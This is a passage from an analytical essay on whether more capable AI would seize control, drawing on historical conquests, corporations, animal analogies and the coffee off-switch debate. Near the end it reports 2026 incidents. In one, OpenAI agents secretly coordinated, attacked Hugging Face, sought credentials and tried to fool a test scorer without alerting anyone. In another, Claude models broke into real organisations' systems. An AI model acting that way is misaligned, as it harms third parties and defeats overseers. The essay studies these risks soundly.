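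Cotra compares the hiring process to training an AI. Developers reward behaviour that looks good to them and cannot easily see the motives behind it, so they might select a Sycophant or a Schemer without knowing it.

Hanson and Cotra could both be right, because they ask different questions. Hanson asks whether a young monarch would benefit from abler ministers, and Cotra asks whether a child could tell which of them to trust. A real child who inherited a trillion-dollar company would also have trustees, courts and probably wary relatives. Cotra leaves them out because the child in her comparison represents people, and every capable adult represents an AI.

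So the comparison depends on whether people will have help from systems able enough to judge the others and honest enough to report what they find. According to Cotra, optimists think developers could reward AI systems for exposing one another's misconduct, while pessimists expect that Schemers will do better by working together once they are collectively stronger than people. The Manchus had some success in getting officials to inform on one another, but those officials were competing for promotion and the emperor had the power to reward them. Someone who informed on the Janissaries to Osman II would have joined the losing side.

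Unlike the child, developers can also repeat a trial as often as they like and practise on systems too weak to do much harm. Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, repeats the analogy but does not accept that people are doomed if powerful AI arrives soon. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists another objection, that people already own software that does its job far better than they could and have not lost power to it. This is true of a chess program or a tax calculator, but neither could run a company even if given control of one.

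### Corporations

Like Bowkis, Hanson points to corporations as something abler than any individual that people already control. He told the writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that an ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts" and that such organisations seem to serve people reasonably well. Grace turns this into a test of the argument that AI will probably destroy humanity. She takes the argument and replaces "AI system" with "corporation":

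1. Corporations pursue goals.
2. Their goals differ from human goals, since a company that cared only about revenue would eventually harm society.
3. Corporations are far more capable than any one person, so they can gain power over people.
4. Therefore corporations will take control of the future, and it will be very bad.

Corporations cause harm, but few people expect them to end the world. Grace concludes that the argument about AI must be missing a step that would explain the difference.

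Grace anticipates the reply that corporations, unlike AI, are made of people, and answers that anyone who relies on this difference should make it part of the argument. That is fair, and it can be done. To poison a city, a company would need willing chemists, drivers and managers, many of whom would have relatives there. Employees also talk to journalists and testify in court. The East India Company had an army of more than 200,000 men, but the British Parliament was able to take India from it in 1858, partly because the Company's directors and officers were British subjects who accepted Parliament's authority.

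Corporations are also slow because they are made of people, who have to hold meetings and whose departments compete for money and credit. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI might have none of these weaknesses, so governments' success in restraining human corporations is weak evidence of how easily they could restrain such a company.

Most companies that use AI still have human staff, so Grace's comparison remains useful for them, but it becomes less reassuring as AI replaces the staff. A company that replaced its employees one at a time would keep its name, owners and legal duties, but a government investigating it would eventually have nobody to question except the AI.

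## What happens when a more capable society or species meets a less capable one

A company staffed only by AI would be more like a foreign society than a clever adviser, since it would have its own workers, knowledge and chain of command. More capable societies have often conquered less capable ones, while clever advisers seldom overthrow the people they work for. "More capable" again means better equipped, organised or experienced, not more intelligent.

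### Three conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He bases this on three small European forces that seized power over far larger societies in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, according to National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016). From their capital, Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs ruled 400 to 500 small states with five to six million people, at least 10,000 for every Spanish soldier. Cortés was disobeying his governor, and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan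 with heavy losses. He attacked again in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean. His opponents had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

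Kokotajlo doesn't think technology explains all of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had more experience of conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

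If Kokotajlo is right, an AI might be able to take power without miraculous weapons, using somewhat better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, and the help of some human followers. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side.

### Disease and allies

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztecs' new emperor, and an epidemic had helped start the Inca civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that disease could hardly have reduced the empires' strength by more than 90 percent, which would still have left them far stronger than the Spanish. Barnett replied that a civilisation that loses 90 percent of its people has more or less stopped existing. He is right that an army without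 commanders is weaker than one of the same size that has them. But losses on that scale took many decades, and both empires fell long before then.

Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down forecasts before reading one of these histories and scored them afterwards. Disease killed many of Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Cortés had also ruled through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, so Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox above 10 percent and possibly above 50. Horses were more useful than guns. Kokotajlo judged it "unclear" whether the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy, although that claim was half of his own explanation.

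Kokotajlo had read William Prescott's history from the 1840s, which historians have spent the past thirty years arguing against. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Local peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spanish for their own political reasons. Stefan Rinke's book, one of the eight, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Kokotajlo's own figures fit this account, since they imply that only one in every 80 to 200 attackers was Spanish.

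Matthew Restall, another of the eight authors, also doubts the story of the captive emperor. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), he argues that Cortés invented much of it to impress the king of Spain. If those months of indirect rule never happened, Kokotajlo loses his best evidence that Cortés could have won without smallpox.

Unlike historians who play down technology, Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), treats it as central to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. She includes ships, navigation tools and printing presses as well as steel and horses. She finds little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously took the Spanish for gods, and argues that they recognised the technical gap at once and responded shrewdly. She attributes the gap to differences in wild plants, not in intelligence. People in the Middle East had wild wheat and peas, which made full-time farming worthwhile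 early, while Mexicans had to spend thousands of years turning a wild grass with tiny ears into maize. Farming led to larger populations, which produced more inventions.

The local allies change Kokotajlo's argument but don't make it less worrying. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without winning, so the Spanish clearly contributed to the victory. They became a rallying point for peoples who already resented Aztec rule and later subjugated those allies too, as Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An AI could similarly gain power without fighting humanity as a whole if rival governments each wanted its help against the others.

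Albuquerque matters to the argument because he had no help from disease, as Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016) points out. But his success was more limited. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching the Mediterranean through the Red Sea. According to New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that Europeans won the Indian Ocean partly by default. The great Asian states cared mainly about land, where the Europeans usually deferred to them. StrategyPage's review of the book notes that between 1500 and 1800 Europeans mostly held only small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia.

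Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes from a long list of failures, but there were some notable failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier come to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed two Spanish governors and stayed independent into the nineteenth century. Neither the Mapuche nor the peoples of Florida had an emperor for the Spanish to capture. Concentrating control in one place makes a society easier to govern, but it also makes it easier for an outsider to take over.

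A commenter on the follow-up went further, arguing that the Spanish had not really conquered the Americas because most people there remained outside their control for generations. Kokotajlo replied that a people is conquered once it has lost its last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This sensible test is much the same as asking when the response window closes, but it is hard to apply at the time. In 1536, more than three years after Pizarro seized the emperor, an Inca army besieged the Spanish in Cuzco and nearly retook the city.

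### Conquerors from the steppe

The more technically advanced society does not always win. In the thirteenth century perhaps a million Mongols conquered China, Persia and much of Russia. Song China, which they finished conquering in 1279, had gunpowder weapons, printed books, paper money and some of the largest cities in the world.

The classic explanation for conquests of this kind comes from the *Muqaddimah* (1377), in which the North African historian Ibn Khaldun attributed them to *asabiyya*, or group solidarity. People in deserts and on the steppe have to defend one another to survive, so they become willing to die for one another, while city dwellers rely on walls and paid soldiers. But once a tribe has conquered a rich state, its leaders get used to luxury, hire soldiers of their own and lose the solidarity that brought them to power. Ibn Khaldun thought a dynasty usually lasted about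 three generations, or 120 years, before a group with stronger solidarity replaced it.

This theory is hard to test because nobody can measure solidarity directly, and people may conclude that the winners had more of it just because they won. The nomads also had a more ordinary advantage. Mongol boys learned to ride and shoot very young, so almost every man could serve as a mounted archer. Song China had better technology in general, but not better cavalry. The Mongols also borrowed technology they lacked. Engineers from the Middle East built the stone-throwing machines that helped them take the Song fortress of Xiangyang in 1273.

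The nomads' advantage disappeared once settled empires had enough guns and could keep an army supplied on the steppe. In the 1750s Qing China destroyed the Dzungars, the last great steppe power. Better technology let the empires win only after it had become useful for the kind of war the nomads fought.

This suggests that an AI far ahead of people in science could still lose to them if people were better at acting together. But if copies of one AI did act together, they would not lose their solidarity through luxury, as Ibn Khaldun thought conquering tribes did.

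### Wars that the weaker side won

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger than the other. The stronger side won 71 percent of them. Its share of victories fell from 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45 percent after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft measured strength by multiplying the size of each side's armed forces, $A$, by its population, $P$. He included a conflict only if

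$$\frac{A_{\text{strong}}\times P_{\text{strong}}}{A_{\text{weak}}\times P_{\text{weak}}}\ge 10$$

A tenfold advantage on this measure is smaller than it sounds, since a country with 3.2 times its opponent's soldiers and population would qualify. The measure also leaves out technology, training and skill, so Cortés's 500 men, by themselves, would count as the weaker side despite their better weapons. The results are therefore poor evidence about whether capability decides wars, though they are good evidence that numbers do not.

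Strategy explained many of the weaker side's wins. When both sides fought the same way, for example army against army, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a conventional army, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time.

Many of these victories were also limited. North Vietnam outlasted the United States and took over South Vietnam, but it never ruled the United States. When Patel raised Vietnam and Afghanistan as evidence that better technology is not decisive, Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in either country but could not suppress an insurgency within the legal and ethical limits they accepted. He thinks an AI with access to the cameras and microphones in billions of phones could easily suppress one.

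Shulman may be too confident about how well surveillance would work, but Vietnam is still not very reassuring. An AI that depended on the power stations and chip factories in a territory could not simply leave, as the Americans could, so it would have a stronger reason to keep fighting.

### National test scores

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for societies than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average test score predicts its prosperity far better than a person's score predicts their income. Jones estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent more pay for a person and about 6 percent more income per head for a country. At those rates, a 15-point difference goes with about 16 percent more pay for a person and more than double the income per head for a country.

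Jones's explanation is that people with high scores benefit everyone around them because they save more, cooperate more and support better policies. He has some experimental evidence that they cooperate more. He reviewed studies in which American students played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

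The national figures are much less reliable. Many come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book had test results for only 81 countries. They estimated the scores of more than 100 others from those of nearby countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in Spain with developmental disabilities. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues showed that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many higher-scoring African samples without applying a consistent rule. A test designed in Europe may also measure something different in people who have had little schooling. For these reasons, the figures are not a sound basis for ranking peoples.

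International school tests are better data. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries and found that those scoring one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster between 1960 and 2000. But many of the tests took place late in that period, so growth could have raised the scores. In 2017, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared the scores with growth in later years and found a weak relationship.

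Averaging alone can also make a national correlation look impressive. Suppose ability and income correlate at 0.3 among individuals, and everything else that affects income is luck. In a country of $n$ people, most of the luck cancels out. If average ability varies between countries by half a standard deviation, the correlation between national averages is

$$r=\frac{0.3\times 0.5}{\sqrt{(0.3\times 0.5)^2+0.91/n}}$$

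With only 10,000 people in each country, $r$ is above 0.99, even though in this example an extra point of ability is worth exactly as much to a country as to a person.

Averaging cannot explain why Jones finds an effect six times as large for countries as for individuals. The most likely alternative is that prosperity raises test scores, because richer countries feed and school their children better. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Government also matters. North and South Korea were one people with one culture until 1945, and the average South Korean now has more than 20 times the income of the average North Korean.

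Jones may still be right that able people who trust one another achieve more together than their individual scores would suggest. This would be important if it also held for groups of AI systems. But the national data are too poor to show how large the effect is, even among people.

### Gorillas, gnats and emus

Comparisons between species involve much larger gaps in intelligence. Russell's example is the gorilla, whose future now depends on people. Grace's counterexample is elephants and gnats. Elephants are far more intelligent but do not rule gnats, and have no obvious advantage in controlling their surroundings.

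The example of elephants and gnats shows that intelligence alone is not enough. But elephants have no tools for controlling gnats and little reason to want to. People have had both the tools and a reason to control the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle. In the 1950s American scientists began breeding screwworms and sterilising them with radiation. They released so many sterile males that the wild flies failed to reproduce, and by 1982 they had cleared the fly from the United States. Keeping it out took constant work, and the fly has since spread north again through Central America into Mexico.

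The Australian campaign against emus in 1932, which Cegłowski cites as a victory for the emus, was also less of a contest than its reputation suggests. About 20,000 emus were damaging the wheat farms of war veterans, according to Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*, and the government may mainly have wanted to look helpful. It sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns. The major claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds per bird. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* describes the historian Murray Johnson's scorn for his report. Even if the figure was accurate, the soldiers killed only about 5 percent of the birds.

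People then went back to paying hunters for dead emus, which worked much better. Australian Geographic's *Looking back* reports that hunters killed about 284,700 emus in Western Australia between 1945 and 1960. The emu population is stable today, but only because Australians wanted to save their wheat, not to exterminate the species. On Tasmania and two smaller islands, where emus had fewer places to escape to, people had already wiped them out in the nineteenth century.

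The emus therefore survived without being in control. So have mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000. Governments and donors pay for rangers and vets to protect them, and the gorillas have no say in whether the payments continue. Many of the other cases also had one answer for survival and another for control:

| Less advanced or less intelligent party | Did it survive? | Who was in control afterwards? |
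|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcalans, as allies of Spain | Yes, with special privileges but terrible losses from disease | Spain, though Tlaxcala kept a local government |
| Mongols in China | Yes | The Mongols, until 1368 |
| North Vietnam | Yes, at an enormous cost in lives | North Vietnam, but only within Vietnam |
| Mountain gorillas | Yes | People |
| Emus | Yes, on the mainland | People |
| Gnats living among elephants | Yes | Neither |

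The Mongols are the only group in the table that ruled a more advanced society. They were the same species as the people they ruled, could talk to them, and had a better army. The comparisons between species include no case where the less intelligent one ruled.

### A clever person or a capable society?

Grace argues that one clever person achieves little alone, which implies that AI could match a society only if it were itself a "society-scale entity". Whether AI becomes one depends partly on choices people still make, such as how many copies to run, whether the copies can share what they learn, and whether they can spend money or send one another messages that no human reads.

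If a bank used a thousand copies of an AI to answer customers and erased each copy's memory after every call, the copies would be like a thousand clerks who had never met. A million copies that ran a chip company, remembered their work and trained their own replacements would be much more like a society. They would have some advantages over Cortés, who needed interpreters to talk to people in Mexico, because AI systems already speak our languages and know a great deal about how we behave. But they would depend on electricity, which people could cut off, while Cortés's men could live on local food.

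If AI stays like the clerks, the evidence about individuals applies to it. Greater ability would bring only a modest increase in power, and the methods rulers have used on clever subordinates would have a good chance of working. If AI becomes like a society, the conquests are the better guide. A moderate lead in technology and coordination might be enough for it to take control, especially if people were fighting one another.

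AI could also change from one into the other without anyone deciding to change it. Companies have good reasons to give their systems longer memories, let them pay suppliers and connect them to one another, because each makes the product more useful. The Tlaxcalans also had good reasons to help the Spanish, since they were defeating an old enemy. But by the time they had to live under Spanish rule, they had helped destroy the power most able to drive the Spanish out.

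## Whether a more capable AI would want to take control

Many capable people don't want to replace their boss, and LeCun expects AI to be like them. But an economist who doesn't try to replace the minister she works for usually wants other things, and removing him wouldn't help her get them. Whether the same is true of an AI system depends on what it is trying to do and how much more of that it could do if it were in control.

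### Dominance as an evolved drive

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in their own ancestors. Clever primates could rise in the group and leave more offspring. But intelligence, they argued, only helps an animal or a machine reach a goal and doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through that process, so they saw no reason for AI to have the instinct.

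Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun think testosterone explains more of it. Hens also support their argument, since they keep strict pecking orders but aren't considered especially intelligent.

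All this is good evidence that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate, but weaker evidence that people are safe. The loggers and farmers who cleared the gorillas' forests wanted timber and land. They had no urge to dominate gorillas, but the gorillas still lost their homes.

LeCun later made a stronger claim in posts that Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. LeCun wrote that evolution had given people drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Some readers accused him of repeating pseudoscience once used to justify slavery. He replied that the existence of hierarchies does not make any of them natural or preordained.

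Even if AI has no evolved urge to dominate, someone would still have to build in a drive to submit, which is unlikely to be simple. The drive would have to hold in situations where the system could get away with disobeying.

### Fetching the coffee

Russell replied to the article in a public online discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a simple decision problem in which a machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off before it gets the coffee, and the machine has a button that would switch off the person.

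If the chance that the person interferes is $p$ and the coffee is worth 1, the machine's expected payoff is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better however small $p$ is. This is true even if the machine has no hatred, ambition or fear of death. It is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can give a system the same reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent interference.

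LeCun replied that once the machine has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. If a safeguard failed, he said, they could change the machine's objective or build a second machine to stop the first. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638. He wrote that a machine powerful enough to ignore retaliation could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

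LeCun makes a good point that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to stay on once it has delivered it, but this applies only to tasks that end. A machine told to keep an office supplied with coffee, or to run a company, never finishes its task, so it always has a reason to stay on.

In the argument about safeguards, LeCun used his employer, Facebook, as an example of how quickly a company can correct an objective. It had stopped choosing what to show people by how much they clicked. Russell pointed out that this meant Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system used by billions of people. Both had a point, since clever engineers had made the mistake LeCun thought only stupid ones would make, and had then fixed it. However, Russell was worried about machines that could stop engineers from fixing them, which Facebook's software could not do.

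Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, suspected that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not be when human survival was at stake.

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, thinks everyone in the debate missed the main question, which is how likely it is that seeking power is a system's best option, or that training teaches it to seek power. In 2021 he and four colleagues proved that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping options open is the best policy for most goals. Suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps nine others possible. If the system is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it does better by staying on nine times out of ten. But the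 proof is about systems that decide perfectly and have goals picked at random, and neither is true of the systems developers have trained.

### When seizing control is worth the trouble

Grace accepts that almost any goal gives some reason to want control. She would like romance, for example, and taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources. But it would take so much of both that nobody looking for a partner should consider it. She thinks the same is true of nearly every human goal, and asks why AI should be different. Taking over might be easier for AI than for her, but it would have to be enormously easier to change from a ridiculous plan into the best one.

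The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an interview with Patel, listed what the answer depends on: how much the AI would gain, how likely it would be to succeed, and how good its alternative is. These can go into a simple formula. Let $a$ be the share of its goal that an AI can achieve by continuing to work for people, $b$ the share it could achieve after a successful takeover, and $q$ its chance of success. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, taking over is the better choice only when

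$$q\,b>a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{a}{b}$$

An AI whose goal is to keep a supermarket's shelves full can achieve 95 percent of that goal by doing its job. Even if ruling the world would let it achieve 100 percent, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. By contrast, if an AI wants to cover as much of the Earth as possible with solar panels, and people would let it achieve only a thousandth of that goal, a one in 500 chance of success would be worth taking.

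So Grace is right about modest goals, at least while a takeover is likely to fail. As AI becomes more capable, $q$ rises, and at 99 percent even the supermarket AI would do better by taking over. The effort required might still deter it. If that effort used up the equivalent of 5 percent of its goal, a takeover wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. But a superintelligence might need much less effort than that.

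Grace gives two other reasons why AI might not try to take control. First, many goals are short-term. Someone playing a timed chess game has no use for a plan to become rich and hire better teachers. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI that does. Second, an AI might not search for the best plan. Grace imagines one that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast sales and plan strategy, but it would not consider rewiring shoppers' brains, because nobody designed it to look for such plans.

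Companies might even prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the firm in ways nobody expected. Grace admits that companies may still build AI that pursues its goals more relentlessly than is good for society, since other people would suffer some of the harm.

Carlsmith also observes that people live fairly comfortably alongside others whose values differ from theirs, but would worry much more if one person could grab enormous power over the rest. In the formula, spreading power out would lower $q$, and letting an AI achieve more of what it wants peacefully would raise $a$. Neither change requires developers to get the AI's values exactly right.

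### Control through what the other party wants

People could also stay in charge of a more intelligent AI if they decided what it wanted. In some natural cases, a simpler party steers a more intelligent one this way, though none of these cases is quite what people would need.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, Patel suggests that in the human brain a less intelligent part directs a more intelligent one. The brainstem, which is very old, doesn't understand what makes somebody successful in a modern city. The cortex, which does most of the reasoning, works that out and then pursues successful partners, as the brainstem's drives direct it to.

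Sutskever finds it mysterious that evolution made nearly everyone care about their reputation. Evolution could easily have connected pleasure to the smell of food, because the nose detects the relevant chemicals. But no sense organ detects a good reputation, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He once wondered whether the genes mark a particular place in the cortex as important, but he rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Since nobody knows what method evolution used, developers can't copy it.

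The method is also unreliable. People use contraception, which lets them satisfy the drive without having the children that made it useful to evolution. And the cortex has nothing to gain by getting rid of the brainstem, because neither can survive without the other, whereas an AI might well survive without people.

Parasites are a closer comparison because they have separate lives from their hosts. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can reproduce sexually only inside cats, and infected rats lose some of their fear of the smell of cats. Cuckoo chicks rely on a desire their hosts already have. In 1998 the zoologist Nick Davies and two colleagues reported that the begging call of one cuckoo chick sounds like a whole nest of young reed warblers, so the foster parents bring it as much food as they would bring a brood of their own.

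The parasite and the chick evolved to do this through natural selection over a very long time, without working out how, and hosts have evolved defences such as throwing out cuckoo eggs. Developers have far less time, and a capable AI might notice what they were doing. People also have protective feelings, as the cuckoo's hosts do, so an AI that seemed lonely or hurt might get a great deal of help it didn't need.

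A human baby shares more interests with its mother than a cuckoo does with a warbler, but their interests still differ. The placenta releases hormones that raise the mother's blood sugar, which gives the baby more to grow on, and her body responds by making more insulin. The biologist David Haig interprets this as a contest over how much the baby gets. After birth, a baby can also lose its influence over its parents when they are desperate. In the 1770s, the foundling hospital in Paris took in more than 5,000 babies a year, and most of them died.

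### Hinton's "AI mothers"

Hinton nonetheless uses mothers and babies as his model for the future. At the Las Vegas conference in August 2025, according to Fortune, he predicted that any intelligent AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He therefore wants developers to stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead. A second Fortune article quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." He explained that you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother", in remarks quoted by TechCentral.ie.

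Hinton's proposal is the opposite of LeCun's plan, in which people remain the boss. If AI becomes much stronger than people, Hinton's is the safer hope, because a threat to fire the AI would mean little, but its motherly concern for people might still protect them. However, a good mother also prepares her children to manage without her, and Hinton's proposal would leave people permanently dependent on AI.

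TechCentral.ie called the idea sexist, though not necessarily intentionally so. A change of name would easily answer that objection, since fathers and adoptive parents look after children too. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Her objection is harder to answer, because parents of any kind give a baby little agency.

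People would also have to create the maternal instinct in AI, as well as appeal to it. A baby's cry works because evolution has already shaped mothers to care, over roughly 200 million years in which mammals that neglected their young left fewer descendants. A female rat that has never been pregnant, for example, usually avoids pups or even attacks them, and the hormones of pregnancy and birth change her behaviour. Evolution produced this instinct through countless failures, but AI developers might not survive a serious one.

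Hinton expects an AI with a maternal instinct to keep it. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he said that most caring AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. That seems right. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child, because she loves the child. But an AI with harmful values would have the same kind of reason to keep those.

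Carlsmith illustrates this by asking people to imagine waking up as the captive of Nazi children who are training them to be good Nazi soldiers. The captive would understand the children's rules perfectly and might pretend to accept them. Patel objected that an AI starts training without much intelligence or any values of its own, so it is more like a toddler whom the children bully for years. The toddler might really grow up to be a Nazi, which in this comparison means the training worked. Carlsmith agreed that this possibility is much of the reason for hope. If so, developers need to teach an AI to care about people before it is clever enough to pretend that it does.

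They would also have to decide whom it should care about. Sutskever favours AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thinks may be easier to build than AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings would then eventually be AIs. If there were trillions of them, an AI that cared about all sentient life might not have much time for eight billion humans.

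### What AI agents did in 2026

During the 2019 debate, LeCun said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents now work on their own for days, and some have done serious harm.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents set out to get a passing score anyway.

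Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the software that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
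| To help other agents | 21 |

None of the agents' reasons was a wish to rule anyone, but two-thirds of the agents wanted resources or access that might be useful later, as Russell's argument predicts. The numbers are approximate because an AI sorted the reasons and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

Hinton's prediction that agents will try to stay alive was less accurate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. One agent with little chance of passing concluded "Sacrifice rational." This is still worrying, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it can be harder to control than a group of selfish individuals.

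Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but the doubts seldom changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Agents often planned to fool the automatic scorer, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in a shorter summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

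The agents' doubts suggest that training had given them something like the safeguards LeCun described. The car had brakes, but they seldom stopped it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic blamed the models' recklessness in pursuing their task and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

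Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When researchers reran parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 seems to have cared too little about the harm it might do. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In reruns that made this harder to believe, it acknowledged that it might do real harm and usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

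Being reckless in pursuit of a goal is different from seeking power for its own sake. A reporter might steal a file to finish a story, but would have no use for more files once the story was done. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, kept secret files on politicians because the files gave him power over them, so he always had a use for more.

The agents in both investigations look more like the reporter, but the evidence is incomplete. The best test would be whether they gave up their access after getting what they wanted. Most of the OpenAI agents never reached that point because their runs ended suddenly on 12 July, and METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. The difference would matter less for an AI with a task that never ends. An AI told to keep increasing a company's profits would always have a use for more money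 and access, even if it did not want power for its own sake.

It is also hard to be sure of any AI's motives. In July Anthropic said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Wijk and colleagues also relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

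Anthropic has made some progress on this. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the improvement, but it could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

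## Whether a fast transition leaves people a chance to shape the outcome

People hope to correct far more capable AI the way Anthropic may have corrected its newer models, by finding a fault, changing the training and testing again. Each round takes time, so the number of rounds depends partly on how fast AI improves. But a slower transition is not obviously better, because people may lose their ways of influencing the outcome in the meantime.

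### Why slower may be safer

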